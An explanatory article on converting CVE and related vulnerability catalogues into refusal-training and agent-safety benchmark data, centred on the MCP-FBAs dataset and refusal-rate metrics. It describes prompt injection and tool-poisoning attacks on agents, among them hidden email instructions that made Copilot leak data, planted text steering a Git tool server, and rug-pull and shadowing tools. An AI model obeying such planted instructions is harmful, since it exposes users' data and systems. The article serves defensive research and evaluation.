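# Turning software vulnerability databases into training and test data for agent safety

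## What vulnerability catalogues contain and what agent safety data needs

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a program's security, whether by reading private data, taking over a machine or crashing the program. Public bodies and companies have catalogued such flaws for more than twenty-five years so that people who run software know what to fix. AI safety researchers now convert the catalogue entries into data for AI agents, which are language models that act on computers as well as answer questions. Some of this data trains agents to refuse requests for attacks, and some tests whether an agent will carry out an attack on request, or whether it can. Nobody wrote the entries for this purpose, and most of the difficulty comes from the difference between what they contain and what training or testing an agent requires.

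### The catalogues

The central one is the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains it with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. A CVE record gives one known vulnerability an identifier, a short description and references. MITRE and a large group of "numbering authorities" (software makers, open-source projects, research firms and national response teams) write the records. The list exists so that they can all be sure they are talking about the same flaw. The contract behind it nearly ended in 2025, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026).

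The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, builds on that list. New CVE records usually appear there within an hour of publication. NIST's analysts then add a severity score, a weakness class and machine-readable product names to some records. NIST formerly aimed to analyse every record, but it now concentrates on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, software that the federal government uses and certain critical software, so many recent records lack this metadata.

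A CVE record describes one flaw in particular software, while a CWE class (Common Weakness Enumeration, also MITRE's) describes a type of mistake that programmers keep making, such as SQL injection, where a program runs a user's input as a database command. Each CWE entry explains the mistake, its usual consequences and ways to prevent it, often with short code samples. MITRE made CWE for developers and for makers of tools that search code for errors.

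MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue describes how attackers behave. Each entry is a technique that real intruders have used, filed under the goal it serves (the "tactic"), with examples of who used it and advice on detecting it. Defenders check their monitoring against the catalogue. Many techniques, such as finding a password in an unprotected file, exploit no software flaw, so no CVE record would cover them.

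Collections of exploits come closer to working attacks. The security company OffSec maintains the Exploit Database, an archive of public proofs of concept (inputs or programs that show a vulnerability can be triggered), mainly for penetration testers and researchers. ARVO, a research dataset, pairs software builds with the inputs that make them fail. It draws on Google's OSS-Fuzz bug-finding service and covers only memory errors in C and C++ (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*). Malicious code needs separate collections because the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. The Open Source Security Foundation, for instance, keeps a public list of software packages published to harm whoever installs them.

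### One CVE record, field by field

CVE-2024-4340 is a convenient example of a catalogue entry. It describes a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that splits and formats database queries. A fix has existed since 2024, and the worst the flaw can do is crash a program. GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the full record.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2024-4340 |
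| Author | JFrog, a software company that acts as a numbering authority |
| Dates | Reserved and published 30 April 2024, last updated 3 November 2025 |
| Affected product | The Python package sqlparse, all versions before 0.5.0 |
| Description | One sentence: parsing a heavily nested list causes a recursion error and so a denial of service |
| Weakness class | CWE-674, Uncontrolled Recursion |
| Severity | 7.5 out of 10, "High": exploitable over a network without a login, with an effect on availability only |
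| References | JFrog's advisory, the code change that fixed the flaw, a GitHub advisory and a later Debian notice |
| CISA's additions | A proof of concept exists, an attacker could automate the attack, the technical impact is partial |

"Uncontrolled recursion" means that a function keeps calling itself, here once for each level of nesting, until Python stops it with an error.

Some of these fields are less reliable than they look. The severity score is JFrog's judgement, and the Linux company Red Hat rated the same flaw "Moderate". The NVD copy has the status "Deferred", and its score and weakness class both come from JFrog. The description just repeats the title. The rules allow this. The CVE Program notes that prose descriptions are "becoming less important" as structured fields take over, and lets authors generate them automatically from those fields. Anyone who gives descriptions to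 a language model as source material should expect many to be as uninformative as this one.

The record is complete under the program's rules, which require at least one product marked as affected or possibly affected, the type or cause of the flaw (with CWE as the recommended vocabulary), a prose description and at least one public reference. The rules don't require a working environment or the steps of an attack. Ullah and colleagues say this is because advisories exist to tell system administrators what to update, and because researchers often keep exploit code confidential for ethical reasons.

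CVE-GENIE, a system in which language models rebuild vulnerabilities from CVE records, shows what an agent task needs beyond what a vulnerability catalogue contains. Its running example is CVE-2024-4340.

The first step is to build the environment. A catalogue entry may list "all versions before 0.5.0" as affected, but a test needs one machine running one version. CVE-GENIE used 0.4.4, the last affected release, and installed it as an ordinary package. Most cases are harder. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a flaw in a WordPress website, which cannot start without a separate database.

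The sqlparse record also contains no instruction for the agent. A builder could ask the agent to crash the parser, repair it, or check whether a company's software contains the vulnerable version. The record supports all three tasks equally well, so whoever writes the instruction decides what the data will measure.

The task also needs a verifier, a program that checks by fixed rules whether the outcome occurred. CVE-GENIE's first verifier looked for the name of the error in the program's output. An agent could have printed that name without triggering the error. A revised version confirmed that a vulnerable release of sqlparse was present and that the error arose inside sqlparse's own code.

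In this case, the steps of the attack were one link away, in an advisory that included a proof of concept. When no advisory supplies one, somebody has to work out the steps from the fix or the source code, and that labour is a large part of what makes rebuilding vulnerabilities expensive.

### Agents, tool calls and MCP

A plain language model takes in text and returns text. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent observes the current state, chooses an action, executes it, and reasons over the result before choosing the next. Each action is a tool call. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, such as "read file" and a file name, and other software runs the tool and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises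 how agents connect to tools. A program that offers tools publishes each tool's name, purpose and expected inputs in a common format, so any compatible agent can use them. This matters for safety data because harm may lie in a sequence of calls that are each unremarkable, such as reading a file and sending a message, which together can be used to steal confidential data.

### Three uses, three kinds of score

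Builders put catalogue entries to three uses, and a number from one says little about the others.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests while still carrying out harmless ones. Each data item pairs a request with the answer the model should learn to give, and data for agents may also include a list of available tools. For the sqlparse record, one item might pair a request to prepare a file that will bring down a colleague's reporting service with a refusal. A harmless counterpart might pair a request to update the library to version 0.5.0 with the update itself. Without harmless requests, a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. Many builders also want falsely benign requests, in which the aim is harmful but the wording lacks the usual signs of harm.

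The usual measure is how often the model refuses harmful requests that it did not see in training. A stricter version counts a request as refused only if the model refuses it in every one of several sampled answers. A high refusal rate is good if the model still helps with the harmless requests. This use needs the least information from a catalogue, because a request is only text and a one-sentence description can be enough to write one. But because nothing is run, there is no check on whether the request still describes the flaw it came from, or whether an agent could have carried it out.

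**Misuse testing** measures whether an agent complies with harmful instructions. Each test item consists of a harmful instruction, a set of real or simulated tools, and a rule for judging what the agent did. The attack success rate is the share of these tasks in which the agent achieves the harmful outcome, so here a lower rate is better. But a low rate is ambiguous, because the agent may have refused or may have tried and failed. A less capable model can therefore look as safe as one trained to refuse, until someone gives it better tools or replaces it with a newer version. To distinguish the two, a test must count refusals and failed attempts separately.

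**Capability testing** measures how well an agent can exploit or repair software, not whether it is willing to. Each test item is an executable task that packages an instruction with a working environment and a program that checks the result. Luo and colleagues build repair tasks. Each contains an instruction written like a user's problem report, files that set up the vulnerable system, a reference fix and two sets of tests. One set checks that the software still works, and the other fails until the vulnerability is gone.

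Tasks of this kind can train a model as well as test it. Luo and colleagues produced more than 1,000 training environments and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on recorded agent runs. Its score on their 190-task repair benchmark rose from 5.3% to 35.8%, above that of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2025. The training also made the model better at using computers more generally, raising its score on Terminal Bench, a general test of command-line work, from 12.5% to 31.3%.

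A high score on a repair task is mostly good news, but on an exploitation task it may be a warning, because it means the model could help an attacker if its refusals failed. Repair and exploitation are hard to separate in practice, since a repair package already contains a running vulnerable system and a test that detects the flaw. A refusal is the result the builder wants in misuse testing, but in an exploitation test it hides the ability the test is meant to measure. Nie and colleagues note that a success rate does not show whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope.

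### Why builders start from catalogues

Since the records lack so much, builders could write their scenarios from scratch, and some do. But the catalogues are attractive partly because of their size, and they grow faster than any team of writers could invent cases. In mid-November, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's new CVE records had passed that figure. Starks gave a count of just over 67,000 in mid-September. If both counts cover the same thing, the monthly rate roughly doubled during the autumn.

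The cases are also real, and tend to be less tidy than invented ones. The CVE Program forbids assigning identifiers to flaws planted for teaching or research, so a record normally points to a mistake in software that people used.

Shared labels also let builders describe a dataset's variety in terms that others can check. Ullah and colleagues, for example, report that the vulnerabilities they rebuilt span 141 CWE classes. Builders can use ATT&CK techniques to describe the variety of behaviour in the same way.

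Dates matter because a model's training data may describe the flaw. Ullah and colleagues chose their language models using 60 records published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the candidates. The method is sensible, but publication dates are less reliable than they appear. Gooding (2026) reports in *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* that MITRE has admitted wrong publication times in most of the recent records it issued itself. Even a correct date shows only the latest time a flaw could have become public, since the rules require some other public reference to exist by then. GitLab's *CVE-2024-4340* (2024), on the sqlparse flaw, is dated 15 April, two weeks before the CVE record appeared.

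Dataset builders first choose which records to convert. They then turn them into requests for refusal training, agent tests based on techniques, weakness classes or malicious code, or executable tasks. They discard anything no agent could carry out with the available tools and decide how to grade the rest. They also decide which requests a model should refuse, and make sure test items don't overlap with what models already know. They can then test whether results carry over to attacks that no catalogue lists, and decide how much of the data to publish.

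## Choosing records: what the catalogues cover and leave out

A dataset made from a catalogue inherits the catalogue's gaps. Before a flaw or an intrusion is listed, someone has to notice it, decide to report it and fit it into the catalogue's format, and each step favours some kinds of attack over others. Because of this coverage bias, refusal training leaves out some kinds of attack, and a test score that seems to cover attacks in general covers only the kinds that people tend to report.

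### How an entry gets in

The CVE list includes only reported flaws in identifiable products. *Unsafe and Unused?* (2026), a study of utility code in mature open-source projects, points out that CVE records lag behind reality because a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time, and disclosure adds further delay.

An organisation's reporting policy also affects how often its software appears. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Linux project became a numbering authority in February 2024 and began assigning CVE identifiers to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had copied into older versions. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) reports a similar effect. From January to April 2026, CVE publications were 46% above forecast, and two organisations that had greatly expanded their output accounted for almost all of the excess. A random sample of records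 will therefore be weighted towards the organisations that file the most.

MITRE's analysts mostly add a technique to ATT&CK after public reports show that intruders used it, so somebody must first have detected the intrusion, investigated it and published the findings. Methods that leave few traces are probably under-represented, and so are attacks on victims who cannot afford an investigation. ATT&CK also doesn't measure how common each technique is, so a test set with one test per technique gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones.

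Collections that draw on OSS-Fuzz are limited to failures a machine can recognise. The service runs open-source programs on large numbers of automatically varied inputs, with detectors that stop a program when it touches memory it should not. This works very well for memory errors in C and C++, but a missing permission check does not cause a crash, so the service rarely finds one. ARVO has this limitation, as does CyberGym, a benchmark of exploitation tasks that draws on the same source. A high score on either is weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a web application.

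### CVE volume and NVD labelling in 2026

Epoch AI counts about 106,000 CVE records published from January to November 2026, compared with about 47,800 in all of 2025. The monthly count rose from 5,649 in April to 9,756 in July, 14,922 in September and 17,223 in November.

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the year's records, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, whose Glasswing programme gives selected organisations a model to secure their software. Many other researchers and companies found the rest of the AI-assisted flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so almost all the flaws in a random sample of recent records will have no known use in an attack.

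The NVD has not kept up with new vulnerability records. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the backlog to February 2024, when a contract for the database's analysts lapsed. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST reports that its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but annual submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record and moved the backlog from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled".

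The published count from the day of the change overstates how many records lack metadata. *nvd gives up* (jericho, 2026) reports that the database's public counts that day listed 123,755 of 344,738 records as "Not Scheduled". But 94,546 records had been "Deferred" the day before, and NIST planned to move the records it had deferred in 2025 to "Modified After Enrichment" because its analysts had already worked on them.

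Poleg, who tracks the NVD on a personal data site, calculates that it gave its own severity rating to over 90% of new records in early 2024 but only about an eighth by mid-2026. The drop is partly deliberate, because NIST no longer routinely scores flaws that the submitter has already scored. Independent checking has declined by that much, but most of the records the NVD did not rate still have a score from someone else.

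The same is true of CWE classes. When the NVD supplies none, the class may come from the submitter or from CISA, which has run its own enrichment programme since May 2024. Better submissions would reduce the dependence on NIST, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) lists the content of CVE records among the four areas that CISA wants to reform. For now, a builder who takes the classes from recent records often relies on the submitter's judgement.

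Severity scores are also a weak basis for selecting records. The inspector general's office had two of its own cybersecurity specialists score each of 69 vulnerabilities under the standard scoring rules, and the two ratings were identical for only eight.

### Sampling by CWE class

Dataset builders often use CWE classes to balance a sample or to collect one type of flaw. Both uses assume that the label describes the flaw accurately.

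In *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 15,556 open-source vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2026. All had public fixes, which makes them the easiest kind to rebuild as tasks. Their automated auditor reads the advisory, the fix and the code, then chooses the CWE class that fits best. A separate component judges whether the NVD's label is defensible. The label matched the auditor's choice exactly in 49.7% of cases. In another 31.4% it was a reasonable alternative, since CWE classes overlap and some contain others. In 3.6% the evidence contradicted it.

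The auditor chose the exact class for only 85 of 100 vulnerabilities that people had labelled by hand, so the figure for exact matches is approximate. The figure for contradictions is more reliable, because the researchers reviewed all 564 of them and confirmed 434, or 2.8% of the whole set.

One of their examples is CVE-2026-26014, which concerns an encryption method that needs a fresh number, called a nonce, for every message. The software picked nonces at random, so they could repeat, and a repeat lets an attacker recover a key and forge messages. The right class is CWE-323, which covers reuse of a nonce, but the NVD chose CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, which describes the consequence. A builder collecting cryptographic mistakes by label would miss this record, and one collecting information leaks would include a flaw of a different kind.

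A correction table would not help much, because the 434 confirmed errors involve 384 different pairs of wrong and right labels, and four out of five put the flaw in the wrong family of weaknesses. Choosing prominent flaws doesn't help either. Labels are no more accurate for critical vulnerabilities than for medium ones, and vulnerabilities with a public exploit in the Exploit Database are mislabelled about as often as the rest. The best predictor of a wrong label that Nong and colleagues found in the metadata was the organisation that assigned the record.

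Vague labels are more common than wrong ones. Over 16% of the assignments use classes that MITRE discourages or prohibits for labelling individual vulnerabilities. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found several of these classes in common research datasets, including "Improper Input Validation", which could describe a large share of software flaws. Datasets drawn from the NVD also contain placeholders for "other" and "no information". If a test set includes any of these labels, some of its per-class scores will have no clear meaning.

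Keeping only recent records with an NVD label tends to bias the sample toward large, established products, because the NVD now prioritizes a narrower set of records. A record for a small open-source tool server for AI agents is unlikely to have a label.

Unreliable labels also weaken claims about how varied a dataset is. For example, Ullah and colleagues' count of 141 CWE classes is only a rough guide to how many kinds of mistake their dataset contains.

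### Skews in the samples that builders draw

Luo and colleagues drew 554 records from May to December 2025 for CVE-Factory, their system for rebuilding vulnerabilities as repair tasks. They prioritized MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weakness classes, but capped the number of records from any one class or code repository to keep rarer kinds in the sample. The sample spans 15 programming languages and 123 CWE classes, but PHP still dominates because so many records concern WordPress plugins. The repository cap probably did little to prevent this, since each plugin is usually a separate project.

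PatchEval, an earlier set of 230 vulnerabilities that security experts rebuilt by hand, covers only Python, JavaScript and Go, with no PHP. Both sets consist of real CVE records, but an agent that is good at one language and poor at another could rank very differently on them.

Luo and colleagues favoured records with a public proof of concept or fix and marked down those that need special hardware or proprietary software, so most device firmware and Windows-only software drops out. In the datasets of real-world vulnerabilities that the 2025 literature review examined, the 25 most common CWE classes typically account for around 80% of the labels, so an average score on such a dataset mostly reflects those classes.

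About 10% of the 190 tasks in LiveCVEBench, the benchmark that came out of CVE-Factory, involve AI software. The examples that the researchers mention are PyTorch and LangChain, which are toolkits for building models and agents. A flaw in such a toolkit is a programming mistake that a developer can repair, like a flaw in any other library, so the 10% figure doesn't show that the benchmark covers attacks that work by deceiving the model.

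### Attacks on the agent itself

An agent reads text such as web pages, emails and the descriptions of its own tools, and it may follow instructions it finds there as though its user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection, or tool poisoning when the instructions are in a tool's description.

The CVE list contains little of this, even among records about MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned "MCP". Removing duplicates and reserved or rejected entries left 108. In 72 of those, "MCP" stood for something unrelated, such as a term in chip packaging. They dropped eight more that mentioned the protocol only in passing and four with incomplete or unconfirmed information, which left 24.

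Two reviewers then checked 30 of the excluded records. The paper reports that they approved every exclusion, but also that they agreed 96.7% of the time, which would mean they disagreed on one record. Either way, the filtering seems to have removed few relevant records. A larger gap is that a keyword search cannot find a flaw in MCP software if the record never mentions MCP. He and colleagues compared their list with several companies' advisories but do not claim it is complete.

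Most of the 24 vulnerabilities are of familiar types. Seven let an attacker inject commands, five give access to files outside a permitted folder and four allow an attacker to run code remotely. Eighteen of the 24 come from software that fails to check its input properly. The researchers studied six cases in detail and found that none required a new attack technique. Attackers can exploit the flaws in tool servers directly, without going through a language model.

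One of the six shows what the CVE list covers and leaves out. Anthropic's tool server for Git, the version-control system, passed some inputs to Git without checking them. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that influences what the agent sends to the tool. CVE-2025-68144 describes the missing check, which Anthropic has since added. The list has no entry for the agent's readiness to act on planted text, although the attack may depend on it.

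Two benchmarks start from the attacker's methods instead. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines 20 attack types. Eleven come from a tool server, four interfere with the host program that runs the agent, and five arrive through the user's input or outside data. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines 12, of which eight are single attacks and the rest are combinations of them. In MSB, the attacker controls a malicious tool server and can plant text in outside documents, but cannot alter the model or the user's request.

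Neither team sorts its attacks by whether they would qualify for a CVE record. Under the CVE Program's rules, the definitions divide roughly as follows.

| What the attacker does | Types in MCP-SafetyBench | Single types in MCP Security Bench | Natural CVE entry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a tool to run harmful commands | Malicious code execution | None | Yes, if the tool should have rejected the input |
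| Uses tools to steal credentials or keep access to a system | Credential theft, remote access control | None | Only if a flaw in a tool makes it possible |
| Changes, forges or replays messages in the host program | Intent injection, data tampering, identity spoofing, replay injection | None | Only if the host lacks a check that it should make |
| Plants false or hostile text where the agent will retrieve it | Retrieval-agent deception | Retrieval injection | Sometimes, if a vendor accepts it as a flaw in its product |
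| Offers the agent a deceptive tool | Six kinds of tool poisoning, function overlapping, preference manipulation, tool shadowing, function return injection, rug pull | Name collision, preference manipulation, prompt injection, out-of-scope parameter, user impersonation, false error, tool transfer | No |
| Gets the agent to use a more powerful tool than the task needs | Excessive privileges misuse | None | Rarely, since the choice is the agent's |

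Deceptive tools make up the largest group. Some have a name close to a trusted tool's or a description that praises them. Others return a fake error message containing instructions, or request information they don't need. In a "rug pull", a harmless tool becomes harmful in a later version.

Deliberately malicious tools don't fit naturally in the CVE catalogue because they work as intended, so there is no mistake for a developer to fix. The CVE Program's rules also exclude general-purpose malicious code. A list of malicious software packages might include such a tool, but only after someone had detected it.

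It is also hard to create a record that attributes the problem to the agent's side, because a record has to name an affected product. Agents normally put tool descriptions into the model's prompt to explain what the tools do, and many models will treat a misleading description as accurate. The problem didn't start with a particular version of any program, and updating one program wouldn't end it.

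A test set built only from CVE records would include almost none of the attacks in the deceptive-tool group. In MCP-SafetyBench, 183 of the 245 test cases are attacks from the tool server, and all 183 belong to this group, as do seven of the eight single attacks in MCP Security Bench. Zhang and colleagues measured attack success rates as high as 75.83% on models from 2025, and found that more capable models were often easier to attack because they followed instructions and used tools better.

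Prompt injection can enter the CVE list when one organisation takes responsibility for a particular product. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that allowed hidden instructions in an email to extract a company's data. Microsoft ran the service, accepted the behaviour as a vulnerability and could fix it. The list will tend to contain the cases that vendors chose to treat as vulnerabilities, so it is a poor guide to how common prompt injection is.

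### What MITRE has added for AI

In 2024 MITRE added two CWE classes relevant to these attacks. CWE-1426 covers software that fails to check what a generative model produces, and CWE-1427 covers software that builds prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions. These classes give researchers a shared name for the problem, but they don't create CVE records, because a numbering authority must first decide that a particular product has a flaw. CWE-1427 is not among the main classes that He and colleagues give for their 24 vulnerabilities.

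ATLAS, a separate MITRE catalogue, comes closer to what agent tests need. Like ATT&CK, it groups techniques by the attacker's goal, but it covers attacks on AI systems. These include training data poisoning and prompt injection, whether by the user or through outside content. In 2025 MITRE added techniques specific to agents, such as corrupting an agent's context.

ATLAS has a looser standard of evidence than ATT&CK because it accepts realistic demonstrations by researchers as well as attacks observed in real use. If MITRE had waited for investigated intrusions in such a young field, the catalogue would be nearly empty. But a listing in ATLAS doesn't mean that criminals have used the technique, so builders should check which kind of evidence each case study offers. ATLAS entries also describe methods in general terms, so they supply even less of a working test than CVE records do.

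### Reported cases and invented ones

The main argument for using catalogues despite these gaps is that the builder of a test did not make up the cases. Zong and colleagues wrote templates for their attacks, used the AI coding tool Cursor to fill them in, and kept the results that human reviewers found plausible and feasible. The method is reasonable and let them cover attacks that have no CVE record, but the same team decided what an attack looks like, how often each type appears and what counts as success. They made three-quarters of the cases server-side because agents commonly rely on third-party tools, so the proportion reflects their judgement of the threat rather than a measured frequency.

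A CVE record usually starts with someone who was looking for the flaw for reasons other than building a dataset, and a fix often confirms that the flaw is real. Catalogues can also correct a dataset builder's expectations about which flaws are common. While converting recent records, Luo and colleagues noticed that flaws in AI tools had become frequent, although existing benchmarks contained none. A team working from its own idea of a typical vulnerability could easily have kept missing them.

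Dates are another advantage, if the conversion preserves them. In the MCP dataset, 20 of the 24 vulnerabilities have only a year, and the software that prepared the data turned a bare year into 1 January, so 14 vulnerabilities appear to date from January 2025. He and colleagues disclose this and flag the affected dates. The original CVE records give the day, so they are a better source for checking whether a model could have seen these flaws in training.

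The claim that these records are independent is weaker than it was a few years ago. If AI tools now find most new vulnerabilities, as Bressers believes, recent records will tend to over-represent the kinds of flaw that AI is good at finding. A capability test drawn from them could overstate how well agents handle flaws in general. Older records avoid this problem, but they are more likely to be in models' training data.

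## Turning CVE text into refusal training data: the MCP-FBAs dataset

Refusal training needs only text, so a builder can convert thousands of CVE records into training data without installing any of the software they describe. MCP-FBAs, a dataset made this way, contains requests for harmful file operations, written for agents that use MCP tools, and harmless requests for comparison. "FBAs" stands for "falsely benign attacks", another name for falsely benign requests. The dataset first appeared in a 2025 paper. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* (Halloran, 2026) describes its construction again and uses it to compare ways of getting models to refuse.

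### From 291,161 records to 1,150 requests

The builders started from the whole CVE list as it stood on 23 April 2025 and discarded almost all of it.

| Step | Number left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| All CVE records | 291,161 | |
| Records on the chosen topics | 34,391 | 11.8% |
| Records judged feasible with the agent's tools | 1,150 | 3.3% |
| Harmful requests for training | 1,035 | 90% |
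| Harmful requests for testing | 115 | 10% |

The chosen topics were running malicious code, gaining remote access, stealing credentials and anything related to Linux. The Linux topic is very broad. The Linux project publishes many bug fixes as CVE records, and few of them relate to what an agent can do to files. This may partly explain why so few records passed the feasibility step.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, converted each record in four stages. It first turned the record into a sequence of Linux commands that would carry out the attack. It then judged whether an agent could achieve the same thing with ten specific tools. If so, it rewrote the commands as calls to those tools. Finally, it wrote a friendly request with the same goal as the original attack.

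The ten tools can read, write, edit, move and search for files, create and list directories, and report on files and permitted locations. None of them runs a program or opens a network connection, so an agent with only these tools cannot trigger most software flaws. The sqlparse flaw, CVE-2024-4340, would probably have failed the first step, because its record describes a crash and doesn't mention Linux. It should also have failed the second, because an agent could write a heavily nested query to a file but couldn't run the parser on it. Attacks pass if an agent can achieve their goal, such as finding a stored password, by reading or changing files.

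In one published example, the user politely asks to look through the logs of Ambari, a program for managing groups of servers, and adds that they might contain hints about credentials. The request would fit a flaw that made Ambari write passwords to its logs, but it doesn't mention a version, and an agent could search the logs of a fully patched system just as easily. In another example, the user asks for "authenticated access" to check a few files and names no product. Translation fidelity is low in both cases because the requests preserve the attacker's goal and, in the first example, the product's name, but not the vulnerability.

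The dataset's 1,150 requests come from 1,150 CVE records, but they represent fewer than 1,150 meaningfully different attacks. Many flaws that differ in the code lead to the same goal, and once GPT-4o has reduced them to that goal, the requests may differ in little more than wording.

The builders vetted 30 of GPT-4o's responses at each stage and 100 of the finished samples, but reported no error rate from either check. Even if all 30 responses at a stage were correct, the true error rate there could still be around 10%. If all 100 finished samples were correct, the rate could still be about 3%. Mistakes at the feasibility stage also change which attacks end up in the dataset.

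### The steps that the records leave out

The 2025 paper treats a CVE record as a full description of an attack's steps, which GPT-4o only has to translate. Studies of CVE records suggest that they often leave steps out.

*Predicting Missing Information of Key Aspects in Vulnerability Reports* (2020) found that over 94% of CVE descriptions stated the impact of the flaw and 62% gave an attack vector, but only about 15% gave a specific root cause. Han, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*, used a language model to extract the same kinds of information from descriptions published between 1999 and 2023. They found the root cause missing from 59% of those in the CVE list. The estimates differ widely, probably because the researchers used different methods and definitions of a root cause. By either estimate,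 most descriptions don't explain what is wrong with the software.

An attack vector also gives much less detail than a set of steps. Han and colleagues define it as how an attack can be executed, and give "remote network access" and "local execution" as examples. Some of the missing information exists elsewhere. When they combined the CVE list with databases from IBM, Japan and China, the share of vulnerabilities with no root cause listed fell to 23%.

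The advisories linked from the records are more useful, but Ullah and colleagues found that for about 49% of the 841 vulnerabilities in their large-scale test, the advisories had no proof of concept either. They selected vulnerabilities with public source code, so the average record may well be worse documented. They also measured how much each kind of information helps, using 15 vulnerabilities that CVE-GENIE could reliably rebuild when given every kind.

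| Information available | Vulnerabilities rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Description, advisory, proof of concept and fix | 15 of 15 |
| No advisory or proof of concept | 11 of 15 |
| No fix | 10 of 15 |
| Description only | 9 of 15 |

Anyone working from descriptions alone would probably do worse than nine out of 15, because these were easy cases and CVE-GENIE could still read the software's source code and run its attempts to see whether they worked. Even for the sqlparse flaw, which has an unusually simple cause, its first run from the description alone failed to trigger the error. A second run succeeded, for a total of 20 minutes and $4.50. Luo and colleagues gave the first agent in their system web search to collect technical details, and let it abandon a record if it couldn't find enough.

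In the MCP-FBAs pipeline, GPT-4o had to fill such gaps. For a famous flaw, it may have reproduced steps from its training data. For an obscure one, it had to infer from the type of flaw how an attack might proceed, where the software keeps its files and what an attacker would want from them. A language model usually writes commands as fluently for a vague record as for a detailed one, so the output gives little sign of how much is guesswork.

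Halloran did not run the tool calls to check whether they would achieve the original attack, and treats both that question and how often such attacks succeed as outside the scope of the work. A full check would have required a working copy of the vulnerable software for each record, and CVE-GENIE rebuilt only about half of the vulnerabilities in its large-scale test.

This choice is defensible, because a request can be good training material even if the attack would fail. If a stranger asks an agent to hunt for someone else's passwords in a log, the agent should refuse whether or not the log contains any, though it is harder to tell whether a given request really comes from a stranger. But the dataset still loses its connection to real attacks. A CVE record is evidence that a particular flaw existed in particular software. Once GPT-4o replaces the flaw with a plausible file operation, that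 evidence no longer applies to the request, and the record mainly serves to make GPT-4o's output more varied.

### What each training example contains

Every training example has a request, a preferred answer and a dispreferred answer. For harmful requests, the preferred answer is a plain refusal and the dispreferred answer is the series of tool calls that would carry out the attack.

Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the harmless requests. The builders asked it for useful tasks for each tool from the viewpoint of people such as a system administrator or an AI researcher, and checked all the results by hand. This produced 1,035 training examples, as many as for the harmful requests. In the harmless examples, the preferred answer calls the right tool and the dispreferred one calls the wrong tool, for instance writing to a file instead of reading it.

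Refusal is therefore never the wrong answer in the training data. The main risk of refusal training is that a model starts to refuse harmless requests. The harmless examples reward helping, which should limit this problem, but they only penalise using the wrong tool, so they don't directly teach the model that refusing an ordinary request is a mistake.

GPT-4o wrote the harmful requests and Claude wrote the harmless ones. The two models phrase things differently, so a model trained on these requests could learn to recognise the phrasing as well as the harm. A test set made by the same process would not show which of the two the model was relying on.

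### Mean, majority and strict refusal

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and comply the next time. The researchers therefore sampled ten answers to each test request. Let N be the number of requests and rᵢ the share of the ten answers to request i that are refusals. There are three natural ways to combine these shares into one score. The last column of the table gives the 2025 results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with the paper's strongest combination of defences.

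| Refusal rate | Definition | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N | 97% |
| Majority | (number of requests with rᵢ > ½) / N | 99.1% |
| Strict | (number of requests with rᵢ = 1) / N | 79.8% |

The model fails on about one request in 111 by the majority rate and one in five by the strict rate. The 2025 paper argues for the strict rate because agents act on their answers. If one answer in ten gives an intruder access to a machine, the nine refusals don't prevent the break-in, and an attacker who is refused can usually ask again.

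The strict rate depends on how failures are spread across requests, as well as on the mean rate. If every answer independently had a 97% chance of being a refusal, the chance of ten refusals in a row would be 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The reported 79.8% is higher because failures cluster on the requests that are harder to refuse, which leaves more requests with ten refusals out of ten.

The bunching can be much stronger. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight model trained to write out its reasoning, the 2025 paper reports a mean refusal rate of 64.3% with one of the defences. If the model's answers were independent, the strict rate would be about 1%, but it was 19.3%. The model refused some requests every time and was unreliable on the rest.

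Strict rates fall as the number of sampled answers rises, so they are comparable only between tests that use the same number. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being a refusal, the strict rate would be 86% with five answers and 54% with twenty.

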